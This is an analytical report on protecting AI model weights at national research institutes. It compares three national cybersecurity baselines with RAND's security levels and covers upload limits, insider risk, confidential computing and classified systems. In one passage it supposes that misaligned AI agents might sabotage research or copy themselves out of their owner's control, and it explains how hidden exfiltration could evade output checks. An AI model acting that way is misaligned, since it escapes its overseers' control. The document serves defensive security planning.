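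A state institute might use such a centre to run a finished model on secret data, but it could not easily develop a model there because researchers constantly change their software.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to the know-how behind AI and found 44 ways to steal it. They renamed the original levels "weight security levels" to distinguish the two scales. An organisation might choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how. But a rival that steals the know-how and has enough computing power may be able to train a similar model, so even perfectly securing the weights would not fully protect the owner's lead.

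### Few copies and narrow access

To protect model weights, an owner has to know where all the copies are. At SL2, RAND allows several copies on servers, but the owner has to either stop staff from making insecure copies or regularly search the network for them. At SL3, weights stay in a few centrally managed places, and employees cannot simply make another copy for an experiment.

Even authorised researchers cannot open the weights file directly at SL3. RAND suggests three ways to let them work:

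- They can use approved programs that take in text, for example, and return only the model's answer.
- They can run any code they like in a secure environment that releases very little data.
- They can work freely on an isolated computer in a room where nobody may bring in or take out electronic devices.

Approved programs suit everyday use, and the isolated room suits research that examines the weights themselves. Many popular tools for debugging models or studying how they work give users full access to the weights, which breaks the SL3 rules. Researchers would have to adapt these tools or use them in the isolated room.

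RAND's SL3 benchmark limits the capped environment to 100 people and the isolated room to 50, and lets only 20 people copy the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to restrict all access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable.

At SL4, every connection to the weights passes through simple, specialised hardware that accepts only a few kinds of request and cannot run other programs. This gives an intruder fewer features to exploit and lets the security team examine those features much more thoroughly.

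### Limits on outgoing data

An intruder can copy most secrets out of a building in seconds, but the weights of a large model are too big for that. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt (2024) therefore suggested limiting the total data that can leave the owner's servers. With such a limit, an intruder may be unable to take the weights even after gaining complete control of the servers.

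Take a model with 400 billion parameters (individual weights), each stored in two bytes. A byte is eight bits, so the file contains:

400 billion × 2 bytes = 800 gigabytes = 6,400 gigabits

At 1 gigabit per second, a common speed for office networks, transferring the whole file takes 1 hour and 47 minutes, so a theft that starts after staff go home could finish long before morning. At 10 megabits per second, the transfer takes 7.4 days, which gives the security team a working week to notice.

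RAND's limits are far tighter. Its SL4 benchmark suggests that the data leaving in a year should total no more than about 5 per cent of the weights' size. For this model that is 40 gigabytes, an average of about 10 kilobits per second, so a full copy would take 20 years. RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit, for instance a cable that cannot carry data any faster, because an intruder with an administrator's password could change a software setting.

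A slow theft gives the owner more chances to catch it. Suppose the security team has a 1 per cent chance each day of noticing a theft in progress. A thief who needs a week has about a 93 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed, but one who needs two years has less than a 0.1 per cent chance. Real chances vary from day to day, and a careful thief will be harder to notice. Delay also makes the stolen weights less valuable as newer models appear.

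However, a thief may not need the whole file. Models often work reasonably well with four bits for each weight instead of 16, and part of a model may be useful on its own. RAND therefore advises owners to assume that the useful file is at most a tenth the size of the original.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full copy (800 GB) | Four-bit copy (200 GB) | A tenth of the size (80 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
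| 1 gigabit per second | 1 hour 47 minutes | 27 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 7.4 days | 1.9 days | 18 hours |
| 5 per cent of the weights a year | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that compressing model weights could cut the time needed to steal them from months to days. A limit of 10 megabits per second would then offer little protection, and even the SL4 limit would leave less room for error.

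RAND's SL5 limit allows up to 50 gigabytes a month to leave the isolated network, whatever the model's size. That is a tiny share of a model of many terabytes, but at that rate all 800 gigabytes of this model could be removed in 16 months. The main obstacle to this would be the rule that several people must approve anything that leaves.

Another difficulty is that the limit has to leave room for the answers legitimate users need. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, call this the main challenge. Ordinary text compresses much better than weights do, so an owner can compress the answers and set a lower limit. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests going further by having the most capable model send very short answers to a weaker model, which would write the full text. A research institute with a few dozen users has an easier task than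 a company with millions, because it sends far less text.

An intruder might also hide pieces of the weights in answers that look normal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking answers for signs of this, alongside limiting outgoing data. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) concludes that such checks can reduce the leak but not stop it, because a server that answers questions must send something out.

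Some of RAND's experts thought data limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. At least one leading developer has adopted them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* names Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### Encryption while the model runs

Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but the computer has to decrypt them to run the model. In a paper on confidential inference, Anthropic explains that methods for calculating with encrypted numbers are still too slow for large AI models. An intruder who controls the computer may therefore be able to read the weights while the model is running.

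Confidential computing reduces this risk by decrypting the weights only inside an isolated part of the hardware. That part runs only code the owner has checked and signed, and it releases the model's answers but never the weights or their key. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was an important next step, although in 2024 the versions for AI chips were immature and did not resist physical attacks.

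Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps two years later. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for some of their protection, so an attacker who compromises that processor may weaken that protection. Chip makers also do not promise protection against physical attacks on the hardware. An intruder might also combine several approved operations to get data out, and this problem remains unsolved. New security features take years to reach a chip, so buyers who want them by 2028 need to press manufacturers now.

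### People and buildings

Insiders already have passwords and know where the weights are. At SL3, RAND calls for background checks on all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code. Employees also need an easy way to report concerns. RAND cites a US defence department study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

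At SL4, people with direct access go through a programme as strict as the one for US staff who handle nuclear weapons. At SL5, nobody works with the system alone, and senior officials and people with sensitive access receive personal protection to make them harder to threaten.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough for SL5, because it lacks a government's powers and access to intelligence. A state research institute may have an advantage if its government will give researchers security clearances. But strict vetting would reduce the number of people it could hire, and might exclude many of its foreign scientists.

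The building must also be secured. An SL3 data centre has at least two locked doors or guarded checkpoints on every route in. Staff search it often for intruders and about once a month for hidden devices. At SL4, nobody may bring a phone near the weights. SL5 adds armed guards and frequent, thorough inspections of the equipment.

Electronic equipment also gives off faint signals that a nearby spy may be able to read. Thiergart and colleagues base their building rules on those for US intelligence facilities, which include shielding against such signals. Their rules also ban cameras, microphones and wireless devices from the protected area.

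### Suppliers and constant testing

An attacker who can't get into a data centre might tamper with its equipment before delivery. At SL3, RAND expects any supplier whose staff or code could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the owner. At SL4, the owner must also have the code inside its hardware audited, and must allow only approved programs to run. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail a strict review because it relies on so much other code, so the owner would need to secure that software or build a replacement.

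For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues want owners to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, and to inspect important parts with techniques such as X-rays. They treat training data as another supply that an attacker could tamper with. Owners would keep new data in a separate area until software and people had checked it, although no existing method reliably detects a skilled attacker's changes.

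The owner also has to test whether these defences work. At SL2, outsiders must attack the system before the owner can consider it secure. At SL3, RAND recommends giving an elite team employee logins and access to the system's design, so that the team can imitate an insider and doesn't spend time learning what a patient spy would already know. The team tests each independent layer separately, and the whole system fails the test if any layer does.

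At SL4, software inside the protected area continually tries to contact the internet to test the defences, and people look for other ways to get data out. The outside testers must also have experience with capable foreign intelligence services. At SL5, a permanent team searches for unknown flaws in the products the system uses.

### What companies disclose and the law requires

AI companies do not usually announce which RAND security level they have reached. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force said that the levels were not public, but personally estimated that most leading companies had nearly finished SL2 and were moving into SL3, and that a few might have begun on SL4. That estimate is now 18 months old, so it is a weak guide to where the companies stand today.

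Other assessments also put the industry well below SL5. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report whose authors believed that neither AI companies nor existing data centres could stop a state from stealing weights. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* concludes that new AI data centres are not on track to resist advanced state attackers, and warns that adding protection after construction is harder and more expensive. These are expert opinions, and companies have good reasons to keep secret the details that would confirm or refute them.

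Laws in California and the EU leave developers a lot of freedom in how they protect weights. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering by insiders and outsiders. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the infrastructure they run on. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, asks them to state which attackers they intend to stop. These must include insiders, and outsiders who do not work for a state.

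None of these rules requires a particular RAND level. A developer must explain its security goal and act on it, but has considerable freedom in how ambitious to make it. This is close to risk-based security, with the added pressure of publication. SB 53 applies its strictest duties to companies with large revenues, so it was clearly not written for foreign research institutes.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its security practices align with California's law and the EU code. According to the company, a separate Preparedness Framework covers its own approach to severe risks, which sometimes goes beyond what the law requires.

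The US federal government does not classify data centres as critical infrastructure, so no federal agency leads on their security, according to American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026). In July, the government's standards institute, NIST, released *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft study of security gaps with basic recommendations.

A government could go further by imposing compulsory security standards on AI developers. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues studied seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They concluded that compulsory standards, backed by inspections, government penetration tests and the power to suspend a developer's operations, could achieve the most security but would also burden companies the most. Voluntary cooperation would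 be a small burden, but companies could ignore it.

### How far to trust the scale

RAND's levels rest on expert judgement. Nobody has published a test of whether organisations at SL3 stop criminal syndicates or those at SL4 stop most spies. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder the most capable states.

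The disagreement is hard to resolve because the best evidence is secret. Several of RAND's experts said the public never learns about the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks. RAND therefore warns that its scores may underestimate what states can do.

RAND's cut-off for a feasible attack is also fairly high. A method with a 10 per cent chance of success scores 1, so the scores alone would not require a defence against it. But small chances add up across methods, as they do across repeated attempts. If an attacker has five such methods, each with an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one works is about 41 per cent. RAND's extra layers of defence should lower this, and the experts could add measures that the scores did not require. Even so, an organisation at the right level for its attacker may face a substantial risk.

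Attackers' abilities are also changing, and RAND's estimates of them date from 2024. In the Institute for Progress's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources. If a criminal group can use AI to discover flaws that once took a state's experts to find, SL3 may no longer stop it. The levels would still describe useful defences, but RAND would need to keep updating its estimates of which attackers each level is likely to stop.

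The greatest uncertainty is whether research can continue at SL5. Researchers need to try new code, bring in data and share results, and each gives an attacker an opportunity. Carrying disks between buildings and waiting for approvals would slow the work, perhaps enough for a less careful rival to get ahead. Thiergart and colleagues hope to limit these delays by keeping most research outside the enclaves, but their design is a first draft, and no AI developer has publicly shown that it can train a leading model this way.

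## Do the three baselines come close to what weights need?

None of the three baselines would give model weights the protection that RAND recommends against a foreign intelligence service. Each covers parts of SL1 and SL2, the levels meant to stop amateurs and ordinary professional hackers, but little of what RAND adds at higher levels. For now the gap probably does limited harm, because most of the publicly known national models either belong to companies or are free for anyone to download. The gap would matter much more if a state institute held a model that other governments could not get elsewhere.

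### Where national model weights are held

None of the three governments appears to publish a list of the models its institutes hold, but institutes and companies have announced some of them.

| Institute or project | Does the baseline bind it? | The weights |
|---|---|---|
| Australia: CSIRO | No | CSIRO decides what to publish |
| Australia: Pawsey supercomputing centre (CSIRO and four universities) and the National Computational Infrastructure (Australian National University) | No | Researchers store their own models there |
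| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Yes | Tests other developers' models and may hold no weights |
| Japan: National Institute of Informatics, LLM-jp models | No | Main models published |
| Japan: Fugaku-LLM, trained on RIKEN's supercomputer | Yes, for RIKEN | Published in 2024 |
| Japan: Swallow models, by AIST and the Institute of Science Tokyo | Yes, for AIST | Published |
| Japan: NICT's language models | Yes | Shared with research partners, apparently not published |
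| South Korea: KISTI's KONI science models | Yes | Published |
| South Korea: government-backed "sovereign" models | No, because companies lead the teams | First models published |

South Korea's main programme for national models supports companies rather than research institutes. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, and provided them with data and computing power. The National Intelligence Service's rules for public institutions don't bind these companies.

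In Australia, the large public research computers belong to bodies outside the Essential Eight mandate, so researchers could train a sensitive model on them without having to follow it.

A thief gains nothing by stealing published weights, but the same institutes may also hold unpublished ones. A project that publishes its finished model may keep earlier versions, including some without safety training. A ministry may want a model that is trained on confidential data and not meant for publication. A company may also lend an institute an unreleased model for testing, although testers can often use the company's own service without holding the weights.

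National models also tend to be fairly small, which makes them easier to steal. In 2023, NICT announced a Japanese model with 40 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 80 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary memory stick.

### Is there an official comparison?

No published mapping appears to compare any of the three baselines with RAND's levels. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model and ISM mapping* links the Essential Eight to controls in the *Information Security Manual* (ISM), and the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) links it to a general catalogue of security controls.

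Thiergart and colleagues wrote their SL5 draft as an addition to the main US catalogue of controls, NIST SP 800-53, and plan to map it to US rules for cloud systems that hold secret military data. Someone could try to link all these documents through the NIST catalogue, but the SL5 draft mostly covers what strict baselines lack, so it would overlap little with a list of eight basic measures.

RAND ties its security levels to some US standards. SL3 includes NIST SP 800-171, which is for contractors that hold sensitive government information, and SL4 includes standards for high-impact systems, as the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points out. SL5 adds protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence. These links don't show where an Australian, Japanese or Korean baseline would fall.

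The marks in the next table are therefore this report's own judgements, not an official mapping. "Required" means the measure is mandatory on the systems that would hold the weights. "Partly" means the rules cover only some systems, or mention the subject but let the institute decide how much to do. "Absent" means there is no such rule. The columns cover only the cybersecurity baselines, not separate laws on secrets or security clearances. Outsiders know the Korean rules largely through summaries and press reports, so the Korean marks are the least certain.

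| Measure, with the RAND level where it appears | Essential Eight Level 2 | Essential Eight Level 3 | Common Standards | Korean rules with N2SF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates within about two weeks (SL1) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Limits on who can open the weights, with logs (SL1) | Partly | Partly | Required | Partly |
| Phishing-resistant login to reach the weights (SL2) | Partly | Required | Partly | Partly |
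| Encrypted storage with managed keys (SL2) | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly |
| Control over every copy (SL2) | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly |
| Guarded data centre (SL2) | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly |
| Attack test by outsiders (SL2) | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly |
| Use of weights only through restricted programs (SL3) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Monitoring for unusual use of the weights (SL3) | Absent | Partly | Partly | Partly |
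| Staff screening and an insider-threat programme (SL3) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Suppliers as secure as the owner (SL3) | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly |
| Only approved programs on the servers (SL4) | Partly | Required | Partly | Partly |
| Isolated storage (SL4) | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly |
| Hardware limit on outgoing data (SL4) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
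| Encryption while the model runs (SL4) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Japan and South Korea have more "partly" marks than Australia because their rules cover more subjects, but this doesn't mean that their institutes are safer. Those rules leave the details to the institute, while Australia's Essential Eight is much more specific about the subjects it covers.

### Reasons for the marks

The baselines do best on logins and updates. Level 2 of the Essential Eight requires phishing-resistant authentication for the agency's systems, and Level 3 extends it to data repositories, where the weights would be stored. Japan's Common Standards require agencies to check users' identities but are less specific about the method. South Korea requires multi-factor authentication only for remote workers and administrators. Even Level 3 allows a month to fix non-urgent flaws in an internal server's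 operating system, while RAND recommends updates within two weeks where possible. Japan and South Korea have no comparable published deadline.

The Common Standards are marked "required" only for access to files, because institutes must keep logs and restrict who can open confidential information. The Essential Eight limits what administrators can do but has no rule on which researchers may read a particular file. N2SF, the Korean framework that sorts data into three classes, limits who can open data, but institutions don't have to adopt it yet.

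The Essential Eight could slightly increase the risk from extra copies of the weights, because it requires agencies to back up their data and each backup of a model is another file to guard. RAND lists forgotten or less secure copies as a separate way to steal weights, and cites a breach at Uber in which attackers found backups of user data in an environment with weaker security. The Japanese rules on storage, transport and deletion would help, as would the Korean classes, but neither clearly requires an institute to search its network for stray copies. Both systems also include encryption but let the institute decide which files need it.

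The Essential Eight doesn't cover buildings or suppliers, and it doesn't require an outside test. In Japan, the Common Standards require secure areas and security terms in contracts, and the IPA simulates attacks on selected systems. South Korean institutions have to control access to their server rooms, the NIS checks the security products they buy, and KISTI has run simulated attacks on research institutes. None of the three baselines meets RAND's requirement that suppliers be as secure as the owner, and none of the testing has to include the weights.

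Level 2 agencies don't have to analyse logs from internal servers, so someone might read the weights unnoticed. Level 3 requires that analysis. IPA and KISTI monitor institutes' networks for signs of attack, which might reveal a large transfer to an unfamiliar address. But RAND calls for staff to monitor how people use the weights, and network monitoring can't easily distinguish a researcher's normal work from misuse.

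The Essential Eight is unexpectedly strict about which programs can run. Level 3 requires application control on internal servers, while RAND doesn't call for similarly strict control until SL4. The Common Standards require agencies to decide which software is acceptable, but a list alone doesn't block other software. N2SF's catalogue includes suitable controls.

Japan's rules mainly let each agency decide how far to separate its networks. South Korea dropped its rule requiring separate networks in 2026, so it would have scored higher for isolated storage a year earlier.

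Four measures are absent from every column: restricted programs, staff screening, a hardware limit on outgoing data, and encryption while the model runs. Governments screen staff under other rules, but only for some jobs. The other three measures protect a single large file that people must use but should not copy, and few government offices have such a file.

Outside the Essential Eight, Australia has begun to write rules for AI models, and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual December 2025 changes* (2025) added most of them. Under these rules, an agency should verify where a model's weights came from and that nobody has altered them. It should also limit how many questions a user can send and hide the model's exact confidence scores. The Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026) explain that attackers can clone a model's behaviour by sending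 it large numbers of questions, which the limits make harder.

These controls deal mainly with tampered models and people who misuse a model through its normal interface. Two others, on detailed permissions and role-based access, could help protect sensitive data from insiders. But an agency can omit all of them without affecting its Essential Eight grade. IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* adds that organisations must select and tailor the manual's controls to their own risks.

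### One institute and three attackers

Suppose a state institute at Level 2 of the Essential Eight keeps an 800-gigabyte model on a Linux computing cluster. Fifty staff and 30 university collaborators log in through an internet-facing server and run their work on internal machines, which read the model from shared storage. Everyone on the project can read the model file.

The institute's grade may be of little use in judging this cluster, because parts of the Essential Eight may not suit Linux servers. For such systems, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight Assessment Process Guide 2022* (2022) tells organisations to consider the directorate's other guidance.

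An opportunistic criminal would probably try a leaked password or a known flaw in the login server. The institute's multi-factor authentication should block a login with the password alone, if it covers collaborators as well as staff. The 48-hour deadline for urgent patches leaves little time to exploit the flaw. If the criminal got in anyway and encrypted the files, the institute could restore them from backups. Most such criminals would not be looking for the model, and might settle for using the cluster's processors to mine cryptocurrency.

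Mistakes in setting up the cluster could still let such a criminal in. RAND reports that hundreds of organisations, including Tesla, left control panels for a popular server-management tool open to the internet with no password. Vulnerabilities in Ray, a tool many AI companies use to spread work across computers, let attackers steal data and computing power. The Essential Eight's rules on patching and logins cover such tools, but the institute can follow those rules only if it knows its researchers have installed the tools.

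A dishonest insider could steal the weights much more easily. The insider already has a login, so multi-factor authentication and patching make no difference. Level 2 would stop an ordinary researcher from gaining administrator rights, but the researcher doesn't need them to read the file. Research networks are often fast, and at 10 gigabits per second the insider could copy out the whole file in less than 11 minutes. No one would be required to check the storage server's logs.

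The number of people with access matters a great deal here. As an illustration, suppose each person has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of being willing to steal the model. The chance that at least one of the 80 users is willing is:

1 − 0.995⁸⁰ ≈ 0.33

If only 20 people could copy the weights, as RAND suggests at SL3, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent. The other 60 could still use the model through programs that return only its answers. The institute would also need screening, an easy way for staff to report concerns, and a limit on outgoing data, none of which Level 2 requires.

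An AI system could also be the insider. Thiergart and colleagues warn that misaligned models might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the owner's control. An institute that lets AI agents run experiments on the cluster gives them some of the access its researchers have. Most of the defences against spies would also help against this threat, although the SL5 draft has no measures specifically for it yet.

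A state intelligence service has time to try several routes. It could recruit one of the 80 users, break into a collaborator's university, or tamper with software that the researchers download. RAND describes a case in which attackers put a malicious package into an early version of PyTorch, a widely used AI tool, and took sensitive data from infected machines. The service might also use a flaw that nobody else knows about, in which case patching deadlines don't help.

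Some Level 2 measures would still hinder the state. It could not get in just by phishing a password and six-digit code, and it would have to avoid the monitored login server or look like a normal user there. But once inside, it might find internal servers with month-old flaws and logs that nobody reads. Under Level 3, the institute would patch urgent flaws on these servers sooner and read their logs, so it would have a much better chance of noticing the intruder.

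It would still leave the file on an internet-connected network, where 80 people could read it. In 2024 RAND judged that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect any organisation's internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

If the institute discovered the intruder, it would have to respond without alerting them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) recommends planning the clean-up on trusted systems separate from the compromised one. This would help remove the intruder from the cluster, but it would not recover a stolen model.

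### A baseline is only a floor

In the baselines' defence, nobody designed them to protect model weights. The Australian Signals Directorate calls the Essential Eight "a minimum set of preventative measures" and tells organisations to add more where their circumstances require it. Making every small tribunal follow rules meant for a secret AI model would be wasteful.

Many models also don't need SL5. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a Google DeepMind framework that calls for security roughly in line with SL2 once a model reaches a certain threshold for helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind reasons that stricter security would sacrifice too much innovation. It also says it follows the goals of RAND's levels rather than the specific measures, so its "level 2" measures may differ from RAND's. An institute with a modest model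 could reasonably aim for SL2. It would then need Level 3 of the Essential Eight for logins to the storage system, along with encryption, control of copies and an outside test.

The reply doesn't settle who must add these measures. In all three countries, the institute itself makes the first and most important judgement about how much protection its data needs, and Geoscience Australia's history gives some reason to doubt that institutes judge this well.

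Governments could reduce this problem by setting a simple trigger for stricter controls. For example, a ministry could require them whenever an institute holds an unpublished model above a certain capability, or one that a company has lent it. The institute would then have to add protection without waiting for agreement on whether a foreign state was interested in the model.

### Moving the weights to classified systems

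A government could treat a model's weights as a state secret if it considered the model important enough. This would fill several of the gaps in the table, because classified systems normally have vetted staff, guarded rooms and separate networks.

Australia has the most detailed public rules. Agencies grade information by the harm its release would do, up to SECRET and TOP SECRET. The *Information Security Manual* lists which controls apply at each grade, and some are stricter at higher grades. For accounts protected only by a password, the Australian Signals Directorate sets a minimum of 15 characters on systems up to PROTECTED, 17 on SECRET systems and 20 on TOP SECRET systems. Staff need security clearances, and an authorised person must approve data before it leaves a SECRET or TOP SECRET system.

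But a higher classification adds little AI-specific protection. The model controls that the Australian Signals Directorate lists for AI development apply equally at every level from non-classified to TOP SECRET. The extra protection comes from controls on the surrounding people, buildings and networks.

Japan would struggle to fit a general-purpose model into its secrecy laws. The Specially Designated Secrets Act, in force since 2014, covers defence, diplomacy, counter-espionage and counter-terrorism, and punishes leaks with up to ten years in prison. A law in force since May 2025 covers sensitive information about critical infrastructure and supply chains, and lets the government grant security clearances to people in private companies. Both laws mainly protect information that a government body holds and has designated, so a research institute could not simply apply them to its own model.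 A model trained on military data would be much easier to bring under these laws than one that was only very capable.

South Korea has three grades of state secret, and people need authorisation to handle them. A model built on defence or intelligence data would naturally belong in N2SF's classified class. An institute might well put an unpublished general model in the sensitive class instead, which has lighter controls. The science ministry and other research funders can also designate a project as a security project, which adds rules on who takes part and on contact with foreigners. The designation could suit a sensitive model at an institute whose ordinary work is open.

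Classified networks are not completely sealed, however. One expert RAND interviewed said tests of secret and top-secret networks found about 300 unintended communications with the outside a year. RAND also cites a study of 17 families of malware, built over 15 years, that used USB devices to reach isolated networks. Security researchers suspected state involvement in every case.

Most thefts through these channels would be slow, but a small model's weights take up little space. Someone with a clearance could also carry the weights out. Protection for top-secret intelligence is only one item on RAND's SL5 list.

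Classification also makes research harder. The 30 collaborators in the earlier example would need clearances or lose their access, and many foreign scientists could not get a clearance. The institute would have to move its expensive processors to the secret network or buy more. It could reasonably accept these drawbacks for a finished model that a few officials use, but perhaps not for one that dozens of scientists are still improving.

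### A separate enclave or a commercial cloud

An institute could avoid most of these costs by moving only the weights. It might store them on a few separate servers, let researchers send work to those servers through approved programs, and leave the rest of the cluster unchanged. This follows the logic of the SL5 draft on a smaller scale, and none of the three baselines prevents it.

The institute could enforce a data limit at the enclave's edge, but a small model would need a very tight one. For an 80-gigabyte model, RAND's SL4 limit would let about 4 gigabytes leave the enclave each year, an average of 1 kilobit, or about 127 characters of plain English, per second. That would be enough for a few people asking questions, but not for a public service or for researchers who need detailed data from inside the model.

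Staff may be harder to find than hardware, because an ordinary institute could not spare a security team of the size RAND recommends for one model. Several institutes could share an enclave, much as South Korean institutes share KISTI's monitoring centre. A shared enclave would have better defenders, but it would also hold more valuable contents, so a government would have to pay for stronger protection as well as the building.

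A commercial cloud could solve part of the staffing problem. RAND notes that organisations gain a range of protections just by using modern platforms and cloud providers. A large provider has guards, current hardware and night staff, which many institutes lack. Governments have also begun to rely on such companies for secret work. In 2024 Australia announced that Amazon Web Services would build a top-secret cloud for its defence and intelligence agencies for at least A$2 billion. That system could in principle hold a national model, although it was not built for civilian researchers.

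Ordinary government clouds have weaker assurances. Japan and South Korea assess cloud services for public bodies. Australia certifies the data centres that host government data, and the Department of Home Affairs says the 2026 release of the PSPF allows for future reforms to that scheme. These checks assess whether a service suits government data in general. None is known to require limits on outgoing data or encryption of a model while it runs.

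A customer's mistakes can also defeat the provider's security. RAND reports that in 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of its own confidential data, including passwords and keys, because an access token for its cloud storage gave more permission than intended. That is more than 45 times the size of the 800-gigabyte model. A less experienced institute could easily make the same mistake.

The provider's own staff are another risk. In theory, confidential computing would keep them from reading the weights, but it still has gaps on current AI chips. An institute that uses a foreign provider also has to consider what that provider's government could demand. If a foreign state badly wants the model, a local enclave with fewer features may be safer than a better-run cloud abroad. The cloud is probably an improvement on a shared research cluster for a model of moderate value.

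### What a working floor would remove

The last reply is the most convincing. Agencies that fully met their baselines would close the routes that take attackers the least effort, and RAND's higher levels depend on this. RAND generally recommends that organisations have mature controls at one level before they spend heavily on the next. Its experts stressed email security, passwords and multi-factor authentication at SL2, where a single neglected system can defeat all the other controls. A hardware limit on outgoing data would do little good if anyone could log in to the server and switch off the cable's monitoring.

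RAND's lower security levels are also achievable. In a 2026 report on the know-how behind AI, RAND noted that the measures at those levels align closely with good industry practice.

Closing the easy routes would force a state to choose which targets get its greatest effort, because even the leading cyber powers can give that to only a handful. A national model weaker than those anyone can download would seldom be worth that effort. If the institute met even Level 3, the state might decide not to pursue the weights.

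However, this protection comes from the model's low value as much as from the institute's defences, and it would disappear if the institute produced an exceptional model. The institute might not realise straight away that it had done so, and many of the stronger measures take months or years to build. A state could steal the weights in minutes while the institute was still planning its enclave. An institute that expects to hold such a model would therefore need to prepare the storage, staff and data limits before training finished.
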